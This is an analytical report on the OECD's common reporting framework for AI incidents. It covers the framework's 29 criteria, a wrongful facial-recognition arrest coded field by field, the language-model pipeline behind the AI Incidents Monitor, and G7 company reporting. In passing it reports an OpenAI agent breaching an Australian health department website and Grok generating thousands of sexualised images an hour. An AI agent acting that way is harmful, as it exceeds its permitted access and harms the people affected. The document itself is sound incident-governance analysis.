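# The OECD's Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents

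## What the OECD proposed and how it chose the criteria

The common reporting framework for AI incidents is a list of 29 criteria, or form fields, for describing an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published it in February 2025. Seven fields are mandatory and the rest are optional. If a hospital regulator in one country and a consumer agency in another both use these fields, people can compare their reports.

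The OECD is a body of 38 member countries whose governments use it to compare and sometimes coordinate policies. Its Decisions legally bind every member that does not abstain. Its Recommendations are not binding, but governments that sign up to one are expected to do their best to follow it. The OECD's AI Principles come from one of these, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The common reporting framework has less standing than a Decision or a Recommendation. It was published as number 34 in a series of policy papers, which are not legal instruments, so it does not require any government to adopt its 29 criteria or any company to file a report.

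### Why agree on a format early

By 2022 several governments were planning schemes for reporting AI incidents, some voluntary and some mandatory. The main example in *Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023) is the European Union's draft AI Act, which included a duty to report serious incidents. Without a common framework, each government would write its own form, and they might differ on whether to count psychological harm. Nobody could combine the reports or notice that the same product was failing in several countries.

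Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, argue that governments should settle the reporting fields before reporting schemes start, because aligning them afterwards would be costly and inefficient. They don't estimate the cost, but the claim is plausible, because an agency that has collected years of reports cannot change what a field means without recoding the old records or leaving them inconsistent with new ones. The time to agree on fields in advance was already running out when the paper was published, since the European Parliament had adopted the AI Act almost a year earlier, in March 2024.

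### What counts as an incident

A shared form is no use if people disagree about when to fill it in, so the OECD defined its terms first. In the definitions that Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out, an AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these harms:

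- injury or other harm to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The definition is broad. It includes development, so a company can cause an AI incident with a system that nobody has used yet. Perset and Aranda give the example of training a model on proprietary material in breach of copyright. Deliberate misuse also counts. Financial loss and damage to a company's reputation fall under harm to property, while damage to a person's reputation falls under rights. Harm to an election counts as disruption of infrastructure in countries that class elections as infrastructure and as harm to communities in others, so two governments can correctly classify the same event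 differently.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. This includes near misses, as well as dangerous features of a system's design, training or setting that have not yet caused a problem. The experts at the OECD's 2022 workshops had discussed these as separate tiers, in which a near miss was a case where harm was avoided by luck and a hazard was a deployment known to be risky. Combining them in the 2024 definition makes the form simpler, but it also gives the same label to a car that almost hit a child and a car with a worrying braking system.

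Three more terms deal with severity. To illustrate them, suppose an AI system sets the chlorine dose at a town's waterworks.

- The system sets the dose too high, and a technician catches it before the water leaves the plant. This is an AI hazard. If the dose could have killed someone, it is a *serious AI hazard*, one that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.
- The technician misses it and thirty people have stomach cramps for a day. This is an AI incident.
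- One of the thirty dies. This is now a *serious AI incident*. A single death is enough, as is serious harm to health, rights, property, communities or the environment.
- Hundreds fall ill, some of them die, the hospitals fill up and the town cannot provide drinking water without outside help. This is an *AI disaster*: a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources.

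A serious hazard that a technician stopped at the last second may deserve far more attention than a minor incident, even though only the incident hurt anyone, so the steps do not form a single scale of importance.

The bigger difficulty is defining "serious". The OECD definition requires disruption to infrastructure to be both serious and irreversible, so a week-long power cut that engineers fully repair might not meet that criterion. It does not require harm to rights or property to be irreversible. Perset and Aranda write that seriousness depends heavily on context and that each jurisdiction may define it differently. Governments were unlikely to accept a stricter definition, but severity is one of the seven mandatory fields, and one country may classify an incident as serious when another would not.

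### Who wrote it

OECD experts had been discussing AI incidents since 2020. In November 2022, OECD staff presented a concept note on a common format to the organisation's working party on AI governance. In January 2023, the OECD set up an expert group with two workstreams, one for the definitions and the format and another for the AI Incidents Monitor, a public database of incidents and hazards found in news reports.

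Four people chaired the group when it produced the 2025 paper: Irina Orssich of the European Commission, Elham Tabassi of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Mark Latonero of the US AI Safety Institute, and Marko Grobelnik of the Jožef Stefan research institute in Slovenia. Karine Perset, Luis Aranda and Bénédicte Rispal of the OECD's staff drafted it. They took comments from national officials, trade union and business advisers, companies such as IBM and Microsoft, and Sean McGregor of the Responsible AI Collaborative, the non-profit that runs one of the databases they drew on.

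The Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that works through the OECD, approved the paper on 13 December 2024. The OECD published it on 28 February 2025.

### From four sources to 29 criteria

Perset and colleagues began with four existing resources and looked at which fields each one used.

The OECD Framework for the Classification of AI Systems, from 2022, helps policymakers describe types of AI system. It has 37 criteria and contains no incidents. The Responsible AI Collaborative's AI Incident Database collects harms and near harms, which human reviewers check. One of its two classification schemes has 70 criteria, mostly about harm, and the other has 18 about a system's goals, methods and failures. The OECD Global Portal on Product Recalls gathers recall notices for products in general from 47 jurisdictions, with 16 criteria for each recall. The AI Incidents Monitor has 27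 criteria.

From these, the drafters identified 88 candidate criteria, sorted them into eight groups they call dimensions, and then cut the list to 29 criteria.

| Dimension | Candidates | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata (title, date and so on) | 14 | 9 |
| Harm details | 17 | 4 |
| People and planet | 10 | 3 |
| Economic context | 11 | 4 |
| Data and input | 10 | 1 |
| AI model | 15 | 3 |
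| Task and output | 5 | 2 |
| Other information | 6 | 3 |
| **Total** | **88** | **29** |

The drafters kept ten criteria because they appear in at least three of the four sources. They call these recurrent, and their examples are the affected stakeholders, the sector and the country. They kept another 19, which they call complementary, because they thought these added something essential that the recurrent ones missed. Examples are details about the person submitting the report and, where it applies, a figure for the amount of harm.

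### Does the method hold up?

The annex gives 37 criteria for the classification framework, 88 for the AI Incident Database's two schemes together, 16 for the recalls portal and 27 for the monitor, for a total of 168. The drafters do not explain how 168 became 88, and they do not list the 88, crediting only a database that the OECD compiled. The AI Incident Database also has exactly 88 criteria of its own, which makes this more confusing, and the drafters do not comment on the match. An outsider therefore cannot repeat the selection or see which 59 candidates the drafters rejected.

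The recurrence rule is objective up to a point. If three separate groups describing incidents all chose to record the country, the country is probably worth recording. But three of the four sources here belong to the OECD, so some of the agreement among the sources comes from the OECD reusing its own categories. The monitor's fields mirror the OECD's own incident definition, and they include affected stakeholders and industry, which the classification framework already covered.

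The choice of sources also determined part of the result in advance. For example, the annex lists nothing like a training-data field for the recalls portal, which covers products in general, and its summary of the monitor doesn't include one either. At most two sources could therefore contain such a field, and a criterion had to appear in three to count as recurrent. A question about training data could only be included as a complementary criterion, however useful it might be to someone investigating a failure. The drafters indicate that technical information was included this way. Only four of the 25 candidates about data and models were kept, compared with 25 of the other 63.

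A more general problem with counting fields is that a database records only what its makers can find out. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that both the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor take their incidents from news articles, while the companies that develop and deploy a system hold the comprehensive data about its failures. A journalist can usually find out the country and the industry, but it is much harder to learn from outside which version of the model was running and what someone had changed the week before. A field may therefore recur across such databases because outsiders can report it, which makes recurrence weak evidence that investigators need it.

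Shared fields do not always have the same meaning either. According to the annex, severity in the monitor mostly concerns physical harm and ranges from hazard through injury to death, while the OECD's own severity scale also covers violated rights and damaged property. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), a study of gaps in existing incident reporting, found that databases do not apply consistent criteria for what counts as an incident. One entry, about the ethics of some authors and how journals screen papers, does not meet the OECD definition.

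The drafters chose the 19 complementary criteria, about two thirds of the total, by judgement. Taking out the ten recurrent criteria left 78 candidates, and the stated reason for choosing these 19 is that they are relevant and provide essential details. The OECD's blog post about the paper, *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, adds that feedback from policymakers and experts influenced the cut from 88 criteria to 29, which is plausible given how many people commented. Neither publication includes the feedback on each criterion.

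An alternative is to start from the purpose of a report and work out what it should contain. Dixon and Frase (2025) did roughly this in *AI Incidents*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research centre. They set out the content that a mandatory reporting regime should include, and proposed that voluntary and citizen reports draw on it as well. This approach also requires judgement, but readers can dispute the reasons. The two efforts were connected, as Heather Frase is among the experts whom the OECD drafters thank, and the centre's taxonomy supplied the 70 harm criteria in the AI Incident Database.

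The OECD's judgement seems to have been fairly good. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares the OECD's fields with those of the centre and the European Commission. It classes the OECD's and the centre's fields as more analytical, because both try to capture causes through detailed categories from the outset. It also finds that the OECD puts more weight on how and where a system was in use. A list built purely by counting would probably have had less detail on causes and on use. Participants at the 2022 workshops had already warned that the causal chain behind an AI incident may be hard to prove, and had wanted clear guidelines separating what "causes" an incident from what merely contributes to it.

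The bias towards what outsiders can know is also defensible. The workshop participants expected most reports to come from people whom AI had harmed, with fewer from industry, and Perset and colleagues wanted a format that anyone could use. Someone wrongly arrested after a faulty face match can name the country and describe what happened, but cannot describe the training data, so a form that required those details would mostly go unfilled.

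### What the paper leaves out

Perset and colleagues acknowledge that their paper does not tell developers, users or governments how to prevent incidents or correct their causes afterwards. The common reporting framework is meant to complement national reporting schemes and leaves their legal requirements in place. They also accept that some regions or settings may need extra guidelines, for instance to get information about causes, the area the 29 criteria cover least, from people with privileged access to a system. Because the paper defines a data format and leaves the design of the form to others, any authority that adopts it can make more fields mandatory than the OECD's seven.

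## The 29 criteria and how a report is filled in

The table below lists the 29 criteria by dimension, gives the answer format that Perset and colleagues set for each, and marks the seven mandatory ones.

| Dimension | Criterion | Answer format | Mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 1. Title | Free text | Yes |
| | 2. Description | Free text | Yes |
| | 3. How the AI system relates to the incident | List, with free text | Yes |
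| | 4. Submitter (role, email, affiliation and so on) | List and free text | Yes |
| | 5. Date of first known occurrence | Date | |
| | 6. Country | List | |
| | 7. Supporting material | Text, links, uploads | Yes |
| | 8. Name and version of the system | Free text | |
| | 9. Organisation that developed or deployed it | Free text | |
| Harm details | 10. Severity | List | Yes |
| | 11. Harm type | List | Yes |
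| | 12. Quantity of harm | List | |
| | 13. Unintended or wrongful use | Checkbox, short answer | |
| People and planet | 14. Affected stakeholders | List | |
| | 15. Impact on human rights | Checkbox, short answer | |
| | 16. OECD AI Principles concerned | List | |
| Economic context | 17. Industry | List | |
| | 18. Business function | List | |
| | 19. Link to critical infrastructure | Checkbox, list | |
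| | 20. Breadth of deployment | Single choice | |
| Data and input | 21. Link to training data | Checkbox, short answer | |
| AI model | 22. Link to the model | Checkbox, short answer | |
| | 23. Usage rights (licence) | List | |
| | 24. Interaction of several AI systems | Checkbox, short answer | |
| Task and output | 25. Task of the system | List | |
| | 26. Highest level of autonomy | Single choice | |
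| Other information | 27. Action taken | List and free text | |
| | 28. Steps to reproduce the incident | Free text | |
| | 29. Anything else | Free text | |

Eighteen of the criteria are lists, single choices or checkboxes. Perset and colleagues prefer fixed answers where possible because these make reports comparable. If one agency types "face matching" and another types "biometric ID" for the same task, a simple count will separate them, but both agencies can pick "recognition/object detection" from a list. Most lists also have an "other" option with room to explain. Free text is for details that no list could cover in advance, such as what happened and how to reproduce it.

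Two of the answer formats look like mistakes. Severity runs from hazard to disaster, but submitters may select several answers, so someone could tick both "incident" and "disaster". The criterion for the quantity of harm offers headings such as deaths, economic losses and compensation, but the annex provides no box for the number.

### Six links between a system and an incident

The third criterion is the main place where a report deals with causes. Perset and colleagues offer six answers. Three of them are for cases where the system was directly involved:

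- Direct cause: the system malfunctioned or gave a wrong output, and this was the main reason for the incident. A self-driving car misreads road signals and crashes.
- Contributing factor: the system played a secondary role. A traffic management system worsens congestion during an emergency response.
- Failure to act: the system missed something it should have caught. A fraud detector does not flag suspicious payments, and someone loses money.

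The other three are for indirect involvement, and in most of them the system may have worked as intended:

- Overreliance and intentional misuse: a user trusts the system too much or abuses it. A doctor accepts a wrong treatment that a diagnosis tool suggested, or someone uses a facial recognition system to watch people without their consent.
- Human error: a developer, operator or user makes a mistake. A data scientist trains a model on flawed data, for example, or an operator misreads a recommendation.
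- Failure to comply with legal frameworks: the system does what its makers intended, but this breaks the law, such as a data protection rule.

Submitters tick every link that applies and can add others.

### A wrongful arrest, field by field

The OECD article about the 29 criteria mentions an Atlanta man who went to jail after a faulty facial recognition match tied him to a handbag theft in Louisiana. *AI facial recognition tech leads to wave of lawsuits from Black plaintiffs* (Thanawala, 2023) gives more detail. In June 2022, someone used a stolen credit card to buy two purses for more than $8,000 at a shop outside New Orleans. According to the man's lawsuit, a detective at the Jefferson Parish sheriff's office relied solely on a facial recognition match to seek a warrant. The detective's affidavit cited a "credible source" and did not mention the software. The Star's *Police in the US used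 facial recognition technology to arrest a man* (2023) reported that a detective in Baton Rouge then adopted the identification for another warrant.

Police in Georgia arrested the man on the day after Thanksgiving, and he spent six days in jail. His family hired a lawyer, who showed the sheriff's office photographs and videos of the man, and the office asked a judge to withdraw the warrant. The office later agreed to pay him $200,000, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*.

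A submitter who relied on the OECD article would get two facts wrong. The article puts the arrested man's jail time at ten days. It also describes the thief as having a small mole on his face, but according to the lawsuit, the arrested man had the mole and the person in the video did not. The ten-day figure may come from a New Jersey case that Techdirt's *Louisiana Cops Use Facial Recognition Tech To Arrest The Wrong Person* describes just before this one. Mistakes like these are a good reason to make supporting material mandatory, because readers can catch them by checking the linked news reports.

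Several answers are easy. The country is the United States, the task is recognition, the industry is policing, and the harm includes a violation of human rights. Other answers depend on who fills in the form:

| Criterion | One careful answer | Another careful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the system | Direct cause, because the match was wrong | Overreliance, because the detective allegedly checked nothing else |
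| Severity | Incident | Serious incident, because six days in jail is serious harm to his rights |
| Date of first known occurrence | July 2022, when police had a warrant | 25 November 2022, when police arrested him |
| Deployer | Jefferson Parish sheriff's office | Baton Rouge police |
| Breadth of deployment | Narrow, one local force | Broad, police forces across the country |

The July date comes from Atlanta Black Star's *Georgia Man Arrested for a Crime*. Either date is defensible, because the OECD's definition of an incident covers a series of events and nobody has said which event determines the incident's date.

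A careful submitter should probably tick both answers to the question about the link. Thanawala, drawing on the lawsuit, reports an email in which a deputy chief said the force had again told its members to find further evidence before using a match to get a warrant. That supports ticking overreliance, but the match was still wrong. However, anyone who later adds up the reports will find this one under both headings, and the ticked boxes won't show which cause mattered more.

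Severity may cause more disagreement, because the OECD leaves the meaning of "serious" to each jurisdiction. Harm type is a little less open to disagreement. The OECD monitor's entry for the arrest, *Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrest and Jailing* (2023), lists five types: human rights, psychological, reputational, economic and public interest. The public interest label is debatable, and a submitter who knew that the jail food made the man sick might add physical harm.

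The submitter field also has a gap. Its options include "I represent a government or regulatory body" and being a user of the system, but none is specifically for an organisation that deployed it. The sheriff's office could therefore truthfully tick the same box as a regulator investigating it.

The framework also has no criterion for race. The man is Black, and Thanawala counted at least five Black people who had sued police, saying that false matches led to their wrongful arrests. A submitter can tick "fairness" among the AI Principles or mention race in the short answer on human rights, but both are optional, so a researcher can't rely on either to find the other cases.

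### What a minimal report would lose

If the submitter fills in only the mandatory fields, the report will have a title, a description, a link such as overreliance, the submitter's details, some news articles, a severity level and a harm type. It will have no separate entry for the date, the country, the police force, the software or its developer. A good description would contain most of these details. Software can extract them if the submitter or the attached material gives them, much as the AI Incident Database already classifies some of its entries by machine.

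Without these fields, it is hard to tell whether two reports concern the same event. The AI Incident Database has this problem even though its entries contain more information. *Incident 440* lists Baton Rouge police as the deployer and both MorphoTrak and Clearview AI as developers. *Incident 515* covers the same arrest but lists the Jefferson Parish Sheriff's Office as the deployer and Clearview AI as the only developer. A third entry, number 598, appears on the database's page for that office. All three have the same date, so a mandatory date would not stop duplicates, but it would give an editor a way to find them.

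Counting incidents per system is harder still. The Marshall Project (2023) reported that, according to Clearview's chief executive, US police had completed more than a million searches on its platform. To compare wrongful arrests with searches, a regulator would need every relevant report to name the system, and would still miss arrests that nobody reported.

There is a good reason to keep the system's name optional, though. The affidavit in this case did not mention facial recognition, so the man could not have learned from it whose software had picked him out. If the form had required a name and version, he might have had to guess them or abandon the report.

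That argument doesn't work for the date and the country. He knew both, as most people reporting harm to themselves would. A hazard may have no clear date or place, so the form could accept "unknown" or "not applicable". Making both fields mandatory with that option would add very little work for submitters and make reports much easier to match.

The checkboxes also need an "unknown" option. If the man leaves "linked to the training data" blank, he may mean that the data were fine or that he doesn't know, and most members of the public won't know. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* proposes that reporters mark their answers as known, estimated or unknown. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a database of incidents involving AI agents in which the fields on how an incident happened are mandatory, but an editor records a field as missing if the evidence does not support an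 answer.

Reports also need updating. The sheriff's office settled in May 2025, two and a half years after the arrest, so a submitter in early 2023 could not have entered the compensation. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* suggests labelling each report as initial, follow-up or final and linking reports on the same incident with an identification number. None of the 29 criteria covers the label or the number, although an authority could add a number when it receives a report.

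### How much a report can explain

The weakest option on the form is "overreliance and intentional misuse". It groups a tired doctor who accepts a bad recommendation with someone who uses facial recognition to spy on people. Better training or a clearer screen might prevent the doctor's mistake but not the spying. Submitters can explain the difference in free text, and criterion 13 lets them flag wrongful use, but a government that counts only the ticked links will get one total for two unrelated problems. Splitting the option in two would be a simple improvement.

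The form also collects little information about technical causes. One criterion covers training data, with a short answer if the submitter ticks the box, and another covers the model. A submitter can also describe how several systems interacted. But there are no fields for the root cause (the underlying fault that set off the rest), logs of what the system received and did, or the safeguards that were in place. In the Louisiana case, an investigator would want to know how confident the software was in its match and whether it showed the detective any other candidates. A submitter could put this under "additional information", but only if they already knew that it mattered.

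These gaps matter more for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and may use other software. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that understanding the causes of an incident can require records of how users interacted with a system, what agents did, and how their tasks or permissions changed. A ticked box for "linked to the AI model" provides little of this information.

One reasonable reply is that a form open to anyone cannot require logs that only a developer or operator has, and authorities that want more information can make more of the criteria mandatory. But these extra requirements may differ between countries. If Canada requires the system's name and Japan does not, a researcher using reports from both can rely only on the fields that both require. As authorities customise the form in different ways, the set of fields guaranteed in every report shrinks towards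 the original seven.

### Two other lists of fields

Dixon and Frase's January 2025 proposal for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) allows for two forms. Organisations that develop and operate AI systems would fill in the full list of fields, while members of the public could use a shorter form covering the incident, the system and the circumstances.

In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) compared the fields of two incident databases, combined them and added what they thought was missing, such as severity, causes and the version of the application. Their schema has 30 fields, four of which hold submission details that aren't made public. The schema doesn't divide fields into mandatory and optional.

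| | Common reporting framework | CSET | Agarwal and Nene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident number | No | No | Yes |
| Date | First known occurrence | Start and end | Date, and time if applicable |
| Place | Country | City, state and country | Geographical area |
| Developer and deployer | One shared field | Details of each | Separate fields |
| Severity | One scale, plus quantity of harm | Seven factors | One field |
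| Causes | Six links, plus checkboxes | Technical and other factors | One field |
| Existing safeguards | No | Yes | No |
| Autonomy level | Yes | No | No |

The seven severity factors in the CSET proposal include how long the harm lasted, whether it can be remedied and whether it fell disproportionately on one group. The last factor would provide a proper place to record the racial pattern in facial recognition cases. The proposal also requires developers to supply a system or model card describing the AI and a datasheet describing its training data, which would give an investigator far more information than two ticked boxes.

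However, CSET assumes a government with the power to demand these documents, which the OECD lacks. It also recommends an independent agency to uncover facts that are not apparent when a report is filed, so even a much more demanding form would leave much for investigators to find. The common reporting framework has its own strengths, including fields for autonomy and for the interaction of several systems. CSET adopted the OECD's categories of harm, so reports made under either proposal could at least be combined by type of harm.

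Agarwal and Nene handle duplicates best, because later reports can refer to an incident's unique number. An editor would still have to notice that two people had reported the same arrest and give both reports one number. Their single field for causes is less helpful than the OECD's six links unless someone adds a list of answers. Their list for telecoms and energy networks includes options such as misconfiguration and security vulnerability, but no option clearly covers a detective who trusted a match too much.

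### An untested form

No published study appears to have tested the 29 criteria on a set of real incidents or measured how often two people give the same answers for the same incident. The closest work, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), uses real cases to test criteria for escalating an incident rather than for reporting one. It reports that no earlier work had stress-tested escalation criteria in this way.

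Perset and colleagues encourage national authorities to try the common reporting framework. An easy first test would be to have several people fill in the form separately for the same fifty news reports, then compare their answers field by field. The comparison should account for chance agreement. If two people each label 80% of cases "incident" and the other 20% "serious incident", they would agree on 68% of cases even if they assigned the labels at random, so 75% agreement on severity would be a poor result.

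## The OECD's two reporting channels: the AI Incidents Monitor and the G7 company reports

The OECD runs two public collections of information about AI risk, but people can't yet use the 29 criteria to file an incident with either. The AI Incidents Monitor, now called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, collects events from the news. The Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD runs for the G7, is a voluntary questionnaire in which companies describe how they manage risks.

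Suppose a chatbot gives a man dangerous medical advice. If newspapers cover the incident, the monitor may well have an entry on it. In its questionnaire, the company may explain how it tests medical advice, but it doesn't have to mention the incident.

### How a news story becomes an entry

Since November 2024, language models have done most of the work of building the monitor. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps:

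1. Event Registry, a news monitoring service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into an "event". The monitor takes only events that carry an AI tag, such as machine learning, self-driving car or facial recognition.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
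3. The models then classify each article separately, using its content. The event takes the most common label among its articles, so an "incident" with three articles becomes a hazard if two of them are about hazards. If no article describes an incident or a hazard, the event drops out.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and tags from three articles by different outlets. The monitor chooses these by how highly each outlet ranks in its own country.
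5. Software finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar to the new one. It does this by turning each summary into a list of numbers and measuring the angle between the lists (cosine similarity). Then o3-mini decides whether any of the ten belong with the new event.

The article check in step 3 is a sensible safeguard because a short summary can mislead, but a majority of articles can also be wrong. If two early articles report that a driverless car nearly hit a cyclist, and a third reports that the cyclist broke a wrist, the majority vote classifies the event as a hazard rather than an incident.

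The process runs daily and covers events that are one to four days old. The OECD warns that articles published later are likely to become separate events. The Louisiana wrongful arrest case could therefore produce several entries, because the arrest, the lawsuit and the settlement were spread over two and a half years.

The monitor can also miss incidents entirely. The detective's affidavit in that case did not mention the software. A journalist who relied on the affidavit would have written a story about a mistaken arrest, with nothing in it to trigger an AI tag.

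The models analyse about 1,000 AI events a day and reject nearly all of them, so even a small error rate can make a large share of the new entries wrong. If 20 of the events were incidents or hazards, and the models accepted all 20 along with 1% of the other 980, about ten of the 30 new entries, or a third, would be wrong. The OECD gives no error rates in its description of the monitor and says it does not independently verify the information there.

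The description also seems to be out of date. The OECD had the same text online in September 2025 and December 2026, and it lists three classes: incident, hazard and unrelated. But the explanations that accompany entries on the front page of the OECD's monitor, *AIM*, now also refer to "complementary information", such as an update on an old incident, and "beneficial use". The classes have changed without a new description, so the models may have too.

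### Ten a day or thirty?

The methodology page gives the monitor's output as around ten incidents or hazards a day in a table, but as 30 a day in a note below the table.

Both figures fit some of the data. In August 2025, the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* put the monitor's 2025 average at about 330 reports a month, or 11 a day. The OECD listed about 18,935 entries on 12 November 2026 and about 19,660 on 6 December, an increase of about 725 in 24 days, or 30 a day.

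Both figures, ten and 30, were already on the page in September 2025, so growth since then can't explain the difference. One might count events before the software merges duplicates and the other after, but this isn't stated on the page. It is better to calculate a rate from dated totals, though even that is rough, because the OECD has also been reclassifying events from before November 2024.

Either figure is large compared with the AI Incident Database, which people check by hand. According to the Anti-Corruption Report, that database had 1,140 incidents in total by August 2025. The monitor was adding that many in about three and a half months.

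### What the monitor counts

Of the 20 entries at the top of its front page on 6 December 2026, the monitor classed eight as incidents and twelve as hazards.

Some clearly belong there, such as a case in Vietnam in which the owner of a fabric brand faced prosecution after using ChatGPT and other AI tools to copy a designer's work. Others are doubtful. In Taiwan, a romance scammer sent AI-generated photos to an 81-year-old man and asked him for money, but bank staff and police stopped the man from paying. The monitor classed this as an incident, although its generated explanation describes the harm as "narrowly averted" and a near miss is a hazard under the OECD's definitions.

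Another entry classed as an incident is an allegation that US officials obstructed investigations into the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. The entry's explanation treats the chips as AI systems, but they are hardware that can run AI systems. Nothing in the entry suggests that an AI system malfunctioned or that anybody used one to cause harm.

Three of the entries listed as hazards are warnings from prominent people (the head of MI6, Bill Gates and the investor Jaan Tallinn) rather than hazards themselves, even under the OECD's broad definition. Tallinn warned that unregulated AI could cause human extinction, so his entry has the harm type "physical (death)". A researcher who searches for that harm type without excluding hazards will find his warning among the fatal accidents.

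### Tags from the common reporting framework

Perset and colleagues wanted the monitor to use the 29 criteria as tags for news events. The OECD has done part of this. The table compares the criteria with the tags on the same 20 entries.

| Criterion | How the monitor's tags compare | Entries with the tag, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Country names | 19 |
| Industry | Own list | 18 |
| Harm type | Similar, but divides physical harm into injury and death | 17 |
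| Affected stakeholders | Same labels | 17 |
| AI Principles concerned | Combines some, such as privacy with data governance | 14 |
| Task of the system | Same labels | 9 |
| Business function | Same labels | 2 |
| Highest level of autonomy | Same labels | 1 |

Some of the gaps are reasonable. A warning about extinction has no business function to record, and news articles rarely explain how much autonomy a system had. But the common reporting framework requires a harm type, and three of the 20 entries don't have one.

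The monitor departs most clearly from the 29 criteria in its list of industries. The criteria use the UN's standard classification of economic activities, which statisticians also use for jobs and output. The monitor has its own headings, such as "digital security" and "mobility and autonomous vehicles". These suit news about AI, but they make it harder to compare incidents with the size of an industry. A government that wanted to know whether banks had more AI incidents per worker than hospitals would first have to match the monitor's headings to the UN's.

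The monitor also dates incidents differently from the common reporting framework, which calls for the date an incident first occurred. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian health department website in June, but the monitor's entry is dated 10 November 2026, matching news that Australia's prime minister had announced an AI regulator. A monthly count based on the monitor's dates would place the breach five months late.

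Several other criteria have no tag on these entries, including two mandatory ones: the link between the system and the incident, and the severity of the harm. The OECD's methodology lists severity among the details that o3-mini generates, but the front page doesn't show it. The generated explanations often describe how the system was involved, but in free text, which is harder to count. The entries also have no tags for the names of the system and the organisation behind it. The summaries frequently contain both, so the OECD could probably add these tags easily with the models it already uses.

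### Open submissions

Perset and colleagues planned to let people submit new incidents to the monitor and add information to existing entries. This would have tested the 29 criteria in practice. In September 2025, the OECD described the submission process as "currently being developed".

The methodology page had the same sentence in December 2026, almost two years after the OECD published the criteria. That page alone is weak evidence because it may be out of date, but the front page, which gets new entries every day, also still had the description "automated media discourse monitor" and a beta label.

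Checking submissions may be much of the difficulty. A news article has usually been reviewed by an editor, while an open form can attract spam, duplicates and false accusations against named companies. Perset and colleagues suggest learning from how the AI Incident Database vets submissions. But that database's collection is much smaller, and a form on an OECD website might attract far more reports than the database's reviewers have had to handle.

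The OECD also plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. These would arrive later than early news reports but would often be more reliable, since a court may have examined evidence that journalists never saw.

### Coverage and harm

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) sorts the monitor's media reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of coverage over time. Some shares rise, some fall, and others fluctuate.

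Shares are useful for comparing themes when the monitor as a whole is growing, but a theme's share can fall even as its number of entries rises. If privacy accounts for 40 of 200 entries in one month and 60 of 600 in a later one, its share halves, from 20% to 10%, while the number of privacy entries goes up by half. A theme with a declining share may therefore be causing more harm than before.

The raw numbers also have problems. Five of the 20 entries from December come from a single worry, that AI might soon break the encryption that protects money and data, though nobody had yet used AI to break any. One covers a fund that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance set up in response, another covers Google and Mozilla dropping an encryption standard, and a third covers banks upgrading their systems. The other two describe the same fall in the price of Bitcoin below $50,000, so the merging step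 failed there.

Conversely, a single event can involve an enormous amount of harm. Time reported an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour after an update in late December 2025. A database could record this as one incident or a handful, so a count of entries might give it no more weight than a student cheating in an exam.

Journalists' interest changes too. The first wrongful arrest caused by facial recognition is national news, but the thirtieth may get a paragraph in a local paper or no coverage. The number of entries could then fall while the number of wrongful arrests rises. It could also rise without any change in harm, for instance because more newspapers have hired AI reporters.

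The front page states that incidents have become a smaller share of all AI news, even though they seem to get more media attention. The share could have fallen just because articles about products and investment increased faster than articles about incidents. A government that wanted to know whether AI is getting safer would need a rate of harm per use, like deaths per mile driven, which news reports don't provide.

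The monitor is much better at showing that a kind of harm exists than at counting how often it happens. In November it had an entry on South Korean pupils who used AI smart glasses to cheat in exams. An education ministry in another country can see from this entry that it should update its exam rules, even without an accurate count of cases.

### What companies report to the G7

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 published a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Two of its 11 actions deal with incidents. One asks organisations to identify and reduce vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse after they deploy a system. The other asks them to work towards sharing information and reporting incidents, including with governments, researchers and civil society. The code is voluntary and does not include a form for reporting an incident.

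The G7 asked the OECD to develop a questionnaire, the Hiroshima reporting framework, to find out what companies were doing about the code. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, 20 organisations in ten countries took part in a pilot. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that promised to join the first round, which had a deadline of 15 April 2025. The OECD publishes the answers and encourages companies to update them every year, but it doesn't certify or endorse participants.

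The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* counts 25 reports in 2025, the first year. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, show how much the reports varied in length, listing 23 pages from Amazon, 18 from Hitachi and ten from ABEJA, a medium-sized Japanese company. Their study for Brookings, a US research institute, draws on the reports and on surveys and interviews. They think business customers could use the reports to compare AI products and companies could learn from one another's practices.

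One of the questionnaire's seven themes covers both organisational governance and incident management. A company's answers can show whether it has a process for handling incidents and whom it informs, but not how well the process works unless the company also describes real cases. Staff may ignore even an excellent written procedure when something goes wrong.

### Version 2.0

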